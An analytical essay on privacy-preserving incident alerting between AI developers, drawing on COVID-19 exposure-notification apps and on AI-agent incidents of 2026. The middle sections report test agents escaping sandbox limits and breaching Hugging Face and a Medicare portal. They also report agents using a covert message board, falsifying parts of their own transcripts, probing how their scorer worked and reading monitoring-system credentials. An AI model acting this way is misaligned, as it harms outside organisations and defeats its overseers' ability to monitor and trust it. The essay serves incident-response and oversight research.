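In some cases, demand for secrecy was also weaker than researchers had assumed. If Brandon and colleagues are right, cryptographers spent years working to hide satellite positions that anyone with a good ground station could measure. Before paying to protect parts of an incident report, the developers should check which of them their rivals could discover anyway.

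The most convincing explanation is that the users already had an adequate custodian. The Space Data Association's centre was running before Kamm and Willemson published their method, and AUSTRAC was already entitled to see a great deal of financial data. In both cases, MPC offered extra protection against a body that the users found more or less acceptable.

The Danish sugar beet auction of 2008, which Varkel calls the first use of MPC in a real-world system, fits this explanation. About 1,200 farmers wanted to trade contracts to supply beets to Danisco, the only buyer. They didn't want Danisco to see their bids, which would have revealed how profitable their farms were, and an independent consultant would have been expensive. Danisco, the growers' association and the researchers each ran one of three computers, which found the market price in about half an hour. The farmers traded the contracts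 at that price and used the system again in later years.

These are only a few cases, and intelligence agencies may be using secure computation secretly. Even so, the developers' situation is closer to that of the beet farmers than that of the satellite operators, because no custodian would be acceptable to both blocs. That should make the developers more willing to accept the overhead of secure computation.

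The farmers' auction produced a price at which everyone had agreed beforehand to trade. An alert about a runaway agent gives the developers a server address, and they then have to argue about what to do. Such alerts may also be rare, and a company is likely to cut the budget of a system that has raised none for a year. The developers could reduce this risk by using the same system for alerts about ordinary cyberattacks, which happen often enough to keep the software working and the staff in practice.

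## What did COVID-19 exposure notification show about alerts without a central record?

The COVID-19 apps sent alerts frequently. The app for England and Wales sent about seven million in its first year, without any central record of who had met whom. It used exposure notification, a method Apple and Google released in spring 2020. Each phone records which other phones have been nearby, and warns its owner if one of them belongs to somebody who later tests positive.

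### From a train seat to an alert

Suppose Ann sits next to Bill, a stranger, on a train, and Bill tests positive two days later. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) and *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) explain how Ann gets her warning.

1. Bill's phone creates a new random key every day. From this key and the time, it computes an identifier, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth several times a second. It changes the identifier about every 15 minutes so that nobody can follow the phone around.
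2. Ann's phone listens at least once every five minutes. It stores the identifiers it hears, with the time and the strength of the signal but not the place.
3. After his positive test, Bill can agree to upload his daily keys for the last 14 days or so. If he had stayed healthy, they would never have left his phone.
4. Ann's phone regularly downloads the keys of everyone who has reported a positive test. It can recompute 144 identifiers from each daily key, so Bill's 14 keys take up only 224 bytes but produce 2,016 identifiers.
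5. If Ann's phone finds one of these identifiers in its own store, it estimates how close Bill was and calculates a risk score. Ann gets an alert if the score is above a threshold.

The server has the keys of infected people but doesn't learn whom they met, because each phone does its own matching.

Exposure notification is much simpler than the protocols the five developers need. Bill can let every phone in the country download his keys because they are random numbers that a phone can't link to anything unless it was near his. The developers can't publish their indicators this way, because anyone can look up a server address. Phones also act on a single report, so the system doesn't have to count reports secretly until there are three.

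The alert can still give Bill away. If Ann spent time with only one person that week, she knows who it was.

### Why France and Britain wanted a central server

In France's design, called ROBERT, a person who tested positive uploaded the identifiers their phone had received from other phones, and a central server used them to calculate risk and identify whom to warn. Britain's first app, which the government tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, worked similarly.

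British officials wanted a central server partly to see how the virus was spreading, improve the risk formula and spot suspicious reports. French researchers argued that the Apple-Google design was also worse for patients' privacy. It sends infected people's keys to every phone, and someone with modified software could record when and where their own phone had received a signal from each infected person's phone.

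Opponents were more worried about what a government might do with the server. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) describes centralised systems that record everyone's contacts, so that the authorities can look up a person's contacts even if nobody is ill. The French and British designs collected less, because phones uploaded contacts only after their owners reported being ill. The server could still gradually build up a picture of who had been near whom.

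Apple's Bluetooth restrictions mattered more than either argument. Apple limits what apps can do with Bluetooth when they aren't open on the screen, and it lifted the limit only for apps that used the Apple-Google system. In the Isle of Wight trial, Britain's app detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. The government abandoned that app in June 2020 and launched one that used the Apple-Google system in September. France kept its central server, and its app alerted only 14 people in the first three weeks.

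### Codes, scores and instructions

Without a check, a pupil could falsely report a positive test and send many schoolmates home, so health authorities issued confirmation codes. *A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps* (2022) describes how a health official sends a code to someone who has tested positive, and the person uses it to upload their keys. In England and Wales, the app automatically recorded the results of tests ordered through it, and people who got their tests elsewhere received a code to type in.

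A code proves only that somebody has the virus. Phones accept an identifier up to two hours before or after its proper time, so an attacker could record identifiers outside a test centre and rebroadcast them in an office across town. If somebody at the centre then tested positive, the office workers might get false alerts even though the code was genuine. Most early research on these apps focused on privacy. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal comparison of how well the French and German systems prevented false alerts.

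Many genuine test results never led to an alert. A government press release from August 2021, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, said that people entered about half of all reported tests in the app. The other tests came from people who either didn't have the app or didn't enter their result.

After a user recorded a positive result, the app alerted their contacts only if the user agreed. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) found that 72 per cent agreed in the first three months. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at 40 to 55 per cent over the first year. The two periods overlap, so the estimates don't match very well.

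These losses multiply, so if people entered half of all positive tests and about half of those users consented, only a quarter of positive tests led to alerts. At the peak, 29 per cent of people over 16 had a phone with contact tracing switched on. If users and non-users had mixed at random, the app would have traced about 7 per cent of contacts. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* summarises an early study in Zurich, which found that the Swiss app told only about 5 per cent as many people to quarantine as human contact tracers did.

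Kendall and colleagues report that the alerts usually arrived within four hours if the phone was on, although users first had to wait for the test result.

Health officials also decided what counted as a risky contact. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, give the formula for the app in England and Wales, which divided each contact into periods of up to 30 minutes:

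$$\text{risk} = \text{proximity} \times \text{duration} \times \text{infectiousness}$$

Fifteen minutes at two metres from a person of standard infectiousness scored 1, and the threshold for an alert was 1.11. Beyond one metre, risk fell with the square of the distance, so half an hour at three metres scored about 0.9 and didn't trigger an alert. If the infected person was near the peak of their illness, the formula multiplied the score by 2.5 and the phone gave an alert.

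Officials also chose the instructions in the alert. At first, they asked people to stay at home. From 16 August 2021, they asked fully vaccinated people in England only to consider taking a test.

### Measuring the effect with very little data

The app's designers deliberately collected too little data to follow individual users. Each phone sent a daily report of its model, software version, the user's postcode district and whether the user had received an alert. After an alert, it also sent a separate packet for each risky half-hour, with the distance and duration. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again with a marker added. Researchers could match the two copies to see which exposures had preceded a positive test.

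The packets contained no user numbers, so to link packets from the same person, Ferretti and colleagues used only cases where exactly one phone of a certain model and software version in a certain area had received an alert that day. This let them keep 60 per cent of the packets. It also shows how easy it can be to single someone out in supposedly anonymous data. Developers would be easier to single out, because there would be only five of them, compared with about 20,000 people in a postcode district.

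The analysis covered seven million contacts, and 240,000 of them reported a positive test after their alert. The chance of infection during each half-hour rose almost exactly in proportion to the app's score. But the score left out some important factors, because the phone couldn't detect whether people were indoors or a window was open.

It was harder to work out how many infections the alerts had prevented. Kendall and colleagues multiplied five numbers:

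$$\text{cases averted} = N \times p \times f \times r \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of alerts, $p$ the share of recipients who were infected, $f$ the share of their infectious period still ahead before they would have found out some other way, $r$ the reduction in their risky contacts, and $c$ the number of later cases that each would have caused directly or indirectly. Suppose 1,000 people receive alerts and 60 of them are infected. If half of their infectious period remains, they cut their risky contacts by 60 per cent, and each would have led to five more cases, the alerts prevent 90 cases.

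The app's data gave a good estimate of $N$ and a cautious one of $p$, but the researchers had to make assumptions about behaviour. In one survey, 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in others the figure was over 80 per cent.

Wymant and colleagues therefore also tried a method that didn't depend on these assumptions. They compared neighbouring areas to see whether those with more app users had fewer cases. Areas with more users might have differed anyway, and app use was associated with case numbers from before the app existed. To reduce this problem, they compared only neighbours with similar case numbers before the launch.

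| Study | Period | Method | Cases averted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues | First three months | Model | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 |
| Wymant and colleagues | First three months | Neighbouring areas | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 |
| Kendall and colleagues | First year | Model | 1 million | 450,000 to 1.4 million |

The first estimate is too low if users kept their distance from others to avoid an alert. The second is too high if careful people were more likely to install the app and the comparison didn't fully allow for this. For comparison, England and Wales recorded 1.9 million cases in those three months. Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app prevented about 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a range of 4,600 to 13,000.

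Nobody ran a randomised trial, and both research groups included the app's leading scientific adviser and an employee of an engineering company that helped to build it. The most convincing evidence comes from an accidental experiment on 29 October 2020, when officials changed the app's settings and the number of alerts per case rose by a factor of 2.9. The estimated preventive effect then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, as expected if the alerts were working.

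### The July 2021 "pingdemic"

In summer 2021, cases rose quickly in England and Wales as the government was lifting its restrictions. BBC News' *NHS Covid-19 app pings rise by over 70,000 to new record* reported 689,313 alerts in the week to 21 July. The app advised people to isolate for ten days, but they were not legally required to. Bloomberg News' *Rise in Covid Tracing Alerts Reveals Scale of U.K.'s 'Pingdemic'* described staff shortages that brought some supply chains close to failure.

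The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic later found that about 4.5 million adults, or 7 per cent, were isolating in one week, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*. The app accounted for only some of them, since human contact tracers were also telling people to isolate.

The phones applied the rules correctly. Critics objected that the rules sent too many healthy people home, and only the government could decide what number was acceptable.

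On 2 August the government reduced how far back the app checked for contacts when someone without symptoms tested positive, from five days before the test to two. The Health Secretary, Sajid Javid, said he wanted to reduce disruption while still protecting those most at risk. The risk threshold stayed the same, and the government claimed that the app would still alert the same number of high-risk contacts.

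Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact*, give reason to doubt this claim. In their model, if everybody used the app and followed its advice, the longer notification window would reduce transmission by 52 per cent and the shorter one by 32 per cent. The shorter window would do better only if the longer one drove away more than four in ten of the people who would otherwise use the app and follow its advice.

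The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September, a drop of 24 per cent. Others may have kept the app but ignored it. Even so, fear of losing users alone doesn't seem a strong enough reason for the change. Javid also had to consider the cost of keeping healthy people at home, which the model leaves out. Leng and colleagues couldn't tell from the public data whether the change had kept people using the app, because the relevant figures were already falling before it.

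Alerting only people who had spent at least an hour near an infected person may have been a better option. Ferretti and colleagues found that this would have kept more than 80 per cent of the benefit. It would also have removed over half of the alerts, because half of all contacts lasted less than about 40 minutes. But they published their findings in December 2023, more than two years after ministers had to decide.

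The developers' threshold of three is also a guess, and they may need to change it during an emergency. In Britain, one government could make such a change with an update, but the developers would need both blocs to agree.

### Two servers that add up secrets

Apple and Google later added a system, described in their 2021 white paper, that let health authorities collect statistics without seeing any individual phone's report. A phone could report, for example, whether its owner had received an alert or entered a code. The phone randomly changed some of the answers, split every answer into two pieces by additive secret sharing, and encrypted each piece for a different server.

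In the United States, the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, ran one server, and the National Cancer Institute, a government body, ran the other. Each server added up the pieces it received, and the two sums together gave the total. This put MPC into everyday use on a large number of phones, which few of the government research programmes achieved. It helped that the servers only had to add, and that phone users didn't have to install or understand anything extra.

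The method comes from *Prio* (2017), which also has each phone prove in zero knowledge that its answer is valid, so one phone can't add a million to the total. The answers stay private if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are. An attacker who can block every honest phone except one can learn that phone's answer from the total, although random changes to the answers make the inference less certain.

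*Prio* suggests that an international organisation could put its servers in different countries, so that police who seized one couldn't read the data. Similarly, the two blocs could each run one server for quarterly totals of incidents.

### Two companies and their terms

Apple and Google controlled the operating systems on nearly all the world's smartphones, though they didn't run the tests or the health services. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* sets out their conditions for using the system. Users had to give explicit consent, the system couldn't collect location data, and only public health authorities could use it.

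Governments therefore had to design their apps around Apple and Google's decisions. The Dutch Ministry of Health wrote in a design paper that the choice of protocol had partly determined how its app would work. It expected to need "suboptimal workarounds" and planned to keep checking whether the Apple-Google system was still the right choice.

In April 2021, as shops and outdoor pubs in England were reopening, Apple and Google blocked an update to the contact-tracing app for England and Wales. The update would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the venues they had checked into, which broke the companies' rule on location data.

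The rule protected users from governments that might have kept such data for other purposes. But the people who made the rule couldn't be voted out and didn't have to answer for infections that the blocked update might have prevented. The developers could end up in a similar position if they rely on enclaves, because the manufacturers decide what their chips allow and when to stop supporting them.

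### Millions of similar contacts, a few dissimilar incidents

Exposure notification dealt with one disease that had a widely accepted test, which a new kind of AI incident lacks. The alerts worked only as long as people took the test and reported the result. When the UK Health Security Agency closed the app, it explained that free testing had ended for most people, so users were entering fewer positive results and the app was sending fewer alerts.

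Officials could also adjust the app because they had so much data. Wymant and colleagues estimated that 6.02 per cent of people who received an alert later reported a positive test, with a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point. If the developers get only five alerts in a year and three are genuine, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. That range is too wide for them to decide whether to change the threshold.

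The 6 per cent figure also means that about 94 in every 100 people who received an alert didn't later report a positive test, although some were infected without knowing it. Public health officials could accept this because a false alarm kept one person at home for at most ten days. Developers who had to shut down a major service after every alert would probably stop responding long before they had received a hundred.

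## Would joint computation have helped in the AI incidents of 2026?

The AI incidents of 2026 were few and dissimilar. Judging by the public dates, the developers' alert probably wouldn't have gone off in time in the two best-documented cases, because the people who could have given a warning either didn't know what had happened or knew but waited to give one.

All of these incidents began while developers were testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

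| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face that week, OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI by 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
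| Meta models hack outside systems | Unclear | By 26 August | Unclear | By 26 August |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the Meta case only briefly.

### A match made by hand

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

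Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its network. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

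Private set intersection does this kind of comparison well. Such credentials are usually long random strings, so even swapping hashes of them would have been fairly safe.

Linking reports of a single event is useful in other industries too. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that witnesses to the same accident often know different facts about it. In the United States, air traffic staff file 7 per cent of the reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, and add information to another 7 per cent that others have filed.

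However, the developers' alert wouldn't have linked the two investigations any sooner. Hugging Face isn't a member of the group in the example, and even if it were, only two lists would have contained the indicators, one short of the threshold of three. With a threshold of two, the alert would have gone off on 20 July at the earliest, because OpenAI didn't find the credentials until then. The companies made the connection that day by talking to each other.

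OpenAI could have saved a few days by submitting the names of its own servers, which it already knew, instead of waiting for signs of trouble. If Hugging Face had found the server name by 16 July, a comparison would have produced a match immediately. A match then would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the agents before 19 July, when they read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

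### The portal that nobody was watching

The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had been asked to research medical spending. It retrieved some statistics that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

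About 55 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. Joint computation couldn't have shortened either period. Services Australia didn't know about the breach, so it had nothing to submit and the count would have stayed at one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have found out without the email.

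A much simpler rule would have worked from 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the breach. If OpenAI had been required to notify a system's owner within three days of recording that its agents had entered the system, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. This rule needs no cryptography, because there is nothing to hide from the owner.

### Three developers, one type of incident

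The developers could also have agreed on a short list of incident types, including "a model under test got into somebody else's system". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could all have ticked that entry by 26 August, for a total of three.

The alert would still have come too late to be much use. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, and it told the public the next day. The other two cases could hardly have produced an alert before then.

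The threshold might even have done harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The publicity may have encouraged other developers to check their own records. If OpenAI had relied on a secret tick, the system would have hidden it until two other developers added theirs, and those developers might not have known there was anything to look for.

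Matching would be more useful if several incidents had a common cause that no developer could see alone. Suppose A and D hire the same contractor to test their models, and a mistake in the contractor's set-up lets the models reach the open internet. Each developer knows of one accident and blames its own model. If both submit the contractor's name in confidence, a match would give them reason to investigate the contractor instead. The contractor could have told them itself, but it might prefer not to, or its contracts might forbid it.

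This thought experiment depends on a threshold of two and on A and D listing the contractor before they suspect it. They could do this by recording the same details for every incident, such as the contractor, the cloud provider and the main software. But then popular suppliers would produce many meaningless matches. If a cloud provider hosts 80 per cent of all tests, it will appear in both of two unrelated incidents 64 per cent of the time. A match on a small contractor would be far more informative.

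### Six days inside OpenAI

A server name is easy to compare once somebody has found it. Working out what the agents had actually been doing took much longer.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt tried to do this at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to stay two days but went back twice, for six days in total.

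On the first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI later added about 200 more. They also received 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that the agents had used, most of them fragments of files.

On the second visit, they traced a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and realised that the transcripts they had covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. The agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board.

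Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit, from the extra transcripts, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The examples were small and obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The explanation of the motive changed too. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had produced them. OpenAI later confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

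Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on the investigation and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also had no access to the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published account.

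According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. For example, Hugging Face's staff, with AI help, went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and extracted the indicators. Developers could therefore submit server names and stolen credentials within days, long before they could say how serious the incident was or why it happened.

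### Triage

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there isn't enough time or staff to handle them all at once. A custodian does this whenever it judges how urgent a report is.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a test of hacking skills didn't need to stop. A monitoring tool had detected something scanning the company's research network. The staff had traced the scanning to agents in the test, and had seen that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board.

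On 5 July, after the software store broke down, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Another team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with the July breakdown didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI has since admitted that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

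A rule such as "stop any test in which agents communicate without permission" would have worked, but OpenAI's staff didn't have one in June because they hadn't expected agents to behave this way. OpenAI is now drawing up rules of this kind. They should catch a repetition, but the next incident may involve something nobody has written a rule for.

A rule also needs to account for context. A network scan from a payroll computer would be alarming, but an agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack systems. To see that this scan was different, the staff on call would have needed to know what their colleagues had seen in May, which the alert didn't include.

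Then there is the cost of being wrong. If stopping a test costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth stopping when the probability $p$ of a real emergency satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a pause costs $1 million and an emergency would cost $50 million, the developers should pause once the chance of an emergency reaches 2 per cent. If the emergency would cost only $5 million, they should wait until the chance is 20 per cent. The right threshold depends on the size of the loss, which is often the hardest thing to estimate early on.

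Stopping a test may also hurt different people than letting it continue. OpenAI would have borne the burden of stopping the test in June, while Hugging Face suffered much of the harm from letting it continue. A developer that decides alone may therefore wait too long. This is a good reason to agree on some rules with outsiders beforehand, even if the rules are imperfect.

### One alarm in twelve

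Even an accurate rule gives mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose the five developers record 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are real emergencies. Their rule catches 90 per cent of the emergencies and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless events. It will then raise nine true alarms and about 100 false ones:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.08$$

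Only about one alarm in twelve, or 8 per cent, is real. If an emergency costs $50 million and a pause costs $1 million, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real emergency is above 2 per cent, so it is still worth responding to every alarm. But that would mean about two pauses a week, and the staff would soon be tempted to ignore the alarms.

Requiring three sightings can reduce false alarms. If a harmless event has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on any one list, and the lists are independent, its chance of appearing on at least three of the five is about one in 100,000. In practice the lists aren't independent, because internet-wide scans reach all five developers. The requirement would also have screened out the Medicare breach, which only OpenAI knew about.

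### The American indicator service

Since 2016, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets government agencies and companies automatically exchange indicators of cyber threats, such as server addresses, in a machine-readable format. The service can hide the submitter's name.

In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them, partly because few participants contributed indicators of their own. A 2024 report by the same office found that the number of participants had fallen from about 300 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared had dropped by more than 90 per cent. One important contributor, a federal agency, had stopped sharing because of security concerns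 about the transfer. CISA also had no proper plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

MPC might have eased the security concerns, but it wouldn't have supplied the missing context, and it can make that problem worse. An analyst who receives only a server address from CISA can at least ask CISA about it, but may have nobody to ask if the address comes from a protocol that hides who submitted it.

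The developers would have some advantages over CISA. A group of five can easily notice when one member stops contributing, as long as the protocol shows how many real entries each list contains. The developers would also share far fewer indicators, so their engineers could spend more time on each. But they are rivals, while most of CISA's participants at least had a government in common.

### Taking away the choice to stay silent

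The strongest reason for automatic alerts is that people who know about an incident often keep it to themselves. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI now promises immediate notice.

Government agencies can be just as slow. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of how quickly Services Australia told the privacy regulator about its data breaches. Of the 165 breaches the agency reported over seven years, it reported 117 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, compared with OpenAI's 29 days.

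If the monitoring system sends the alert automatically, officials can't delay it for a month because they are embarrassed or waiting for a lawyer, and nobody can accuse a particular employee of disloyalty for sending it. The developers would also learn something when no alert arrived, because they would know that no one had withheld it.

But if an employee has to enter the incident before the program can send anything, the employee can delay the alert. To prevent this, the developers would have to connect the alert directly to their monitoring tools. Those tools don't recognise every incident. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach in its records, and it has since been spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old data for similar cases.

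AI agents can also interfere with the tools. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's own monitoring system. Even an honest developer could therefore submit a false list if its agents had altered the records.

Automatic alerts might also go out before anyone understands them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis and against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. Other companies alerted on 27 June would have learned that something was scanning OpenAI's network during a hacking test, and they could have done very little with that. A vague alert sent over a government line, such as the planned US-China channel, might even cause alarm.

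The best compromise is probably to send two messages. The first would go out automatically to the owner of any system that an agent seems to have entered, and would give only the time, the system and a contact. The owner could then start checking its logs and replacing credentials straight away, and the developer could admit that it didn't yet know the cause. People would write the second message after investigating.

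Someone still has to be available to read the first message. Services Australia's staff checked their tip-off inbox once a day. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes, including at weekends.

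## Could an AI model inside an enclave supply the missing judgement?

Exact matching also misses incidents that two developers describe in different words. Suppose A reports, "During a coding test, our agent found an administrator's password in an old log file and used it to publish a package on a public software site," and D reports, "A model under evaluation recovered leftover credentials from the build records and uploaded its own code to an external repository."

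A human analyst would see at once that these are the same kind of failure. But the reports share only common words like "a" and "to", so their hashes don't match. D might also have written its report in Chinese.

Some private matching protocols tolerate misspellings and inconsistent formats, but they don't compare meanings. Language models are good at comparing meanings, but running one by MPC is very slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite cryptographic systems that need five to eight minutes for each token (a word or part of a word), even with a small model. At that rate, a 100-word explanation would take more than eight hours. An enclave can run the same model at nearly full speed.

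### A model as the trusted party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capable AI model could take the place of a trusted third party. The parties would agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. In one example, rival research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing. The developers face the same problem, but with lists of incidents instead of projects.

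The proposal has three conditions:

- No memory. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so A's report can't turn up in an answer to E a week later.
- Controlled information flow. Fixed rules govern what enters and leaves, and the parties can verify that the machine is using the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- A trustworthy and capable model. It has to be good at the task and do what all the parties expect of it.

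In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues thought all three were only partly achievable. Even the first was difficult, because the only way to guarantee that the AI chips of the time had been erased was to switch them off and on again. Erasure is harder still for agents that keep notes, and *Forget the Lineage* (2026) is one of several recent papers on that problem.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, and that this is partly unavoidable. The ideal trusted party computes an exact function, but nobody can write an exact function for the question "do these reports describe the same failure?" If the developers defined the function as whatever the model outputs, a model that printed A's entire report would count as perfectly secure.

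In another test, Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a classic puzzle, checking whether a three-colour map of a network ever gives neighbouring points the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, though it did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. That model is now very old, but it still makes sense for the developers to use a model to compare meanings and an ordinary program for exact checks like this one.

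### A model, a monitor and six signatures

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of this kind, which they call a trusted model environment. It has four parts:

1. An enclave made up of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip runs the model.
2. Special training makes the model less likely to repeat details that the data's owner has marked as sensitive.
3. A second model monitors each answer for secrets, including paraphrased ones. If it finds any, it rewrites the answer without them.
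4. The enclave signs a record of each step.

The training is necessary because a model can reveal secrets in its answers even if nobody can break into the machine. An attacker only has to find the right question. Duddu and He can't train the model on every possible question, so they disturb its internal state directly and teach it to keep the secret anyway. In simplified form, the training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that minimise

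$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big[-\log(1 - p_\theta(\delta))\big] + \beta D_\theta$$

averaged over many examples. Here $\delta$ is the disturbance, $\epsilon$ is its maximum size, and $p_\theta(\delta)$ is the probability that the disturbed model reveals a secret. The first term is about 0.01 if that probability is 1 per cent and 2.3 if it is 90 per cent. $D_\theta$ measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original, and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. Without the second term, the model could learn to keep secrets by becoming useless.

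The signed records, or attestations, cover the model, the inputs, the answer, the monitor's verdict, any rewriting, and the fact that a database search went through every record. A could therefore confirm that the agreed model had processed its report and produced this answer.

The signatures don't prove that D's report is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather forecast. Trusted computing can show that the forecast came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

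### What the tests found

Duddu and He tested three small open models from different companies on public benchmarks for three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several private sets have in common, and searching a private database. The ranges below cover the three models. A score of 1 means perfect answers, and leaks are the share of hostile queries that extracted a secret, verbatim or paraphrased.

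| Task | Score, unprotected | Score, protected | Leaks, unprotected | Leaks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 59 to 100% | 1 to 3% |
| Shared categories | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 49 to 100% | 2 to 4% |
| Database search | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.62 to 0.67 | 80 to 100% | 0 to 3% |

The protection works well against these attacks and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The exception is one model whose score for shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Finding shared categories is the closest of the three tasks to comparing incident reports, and none of the scores is good enough for an alert that people have to act on. Larger models would probably do better, but Duddu and He chose small ones so that everything would fit on a single chip.

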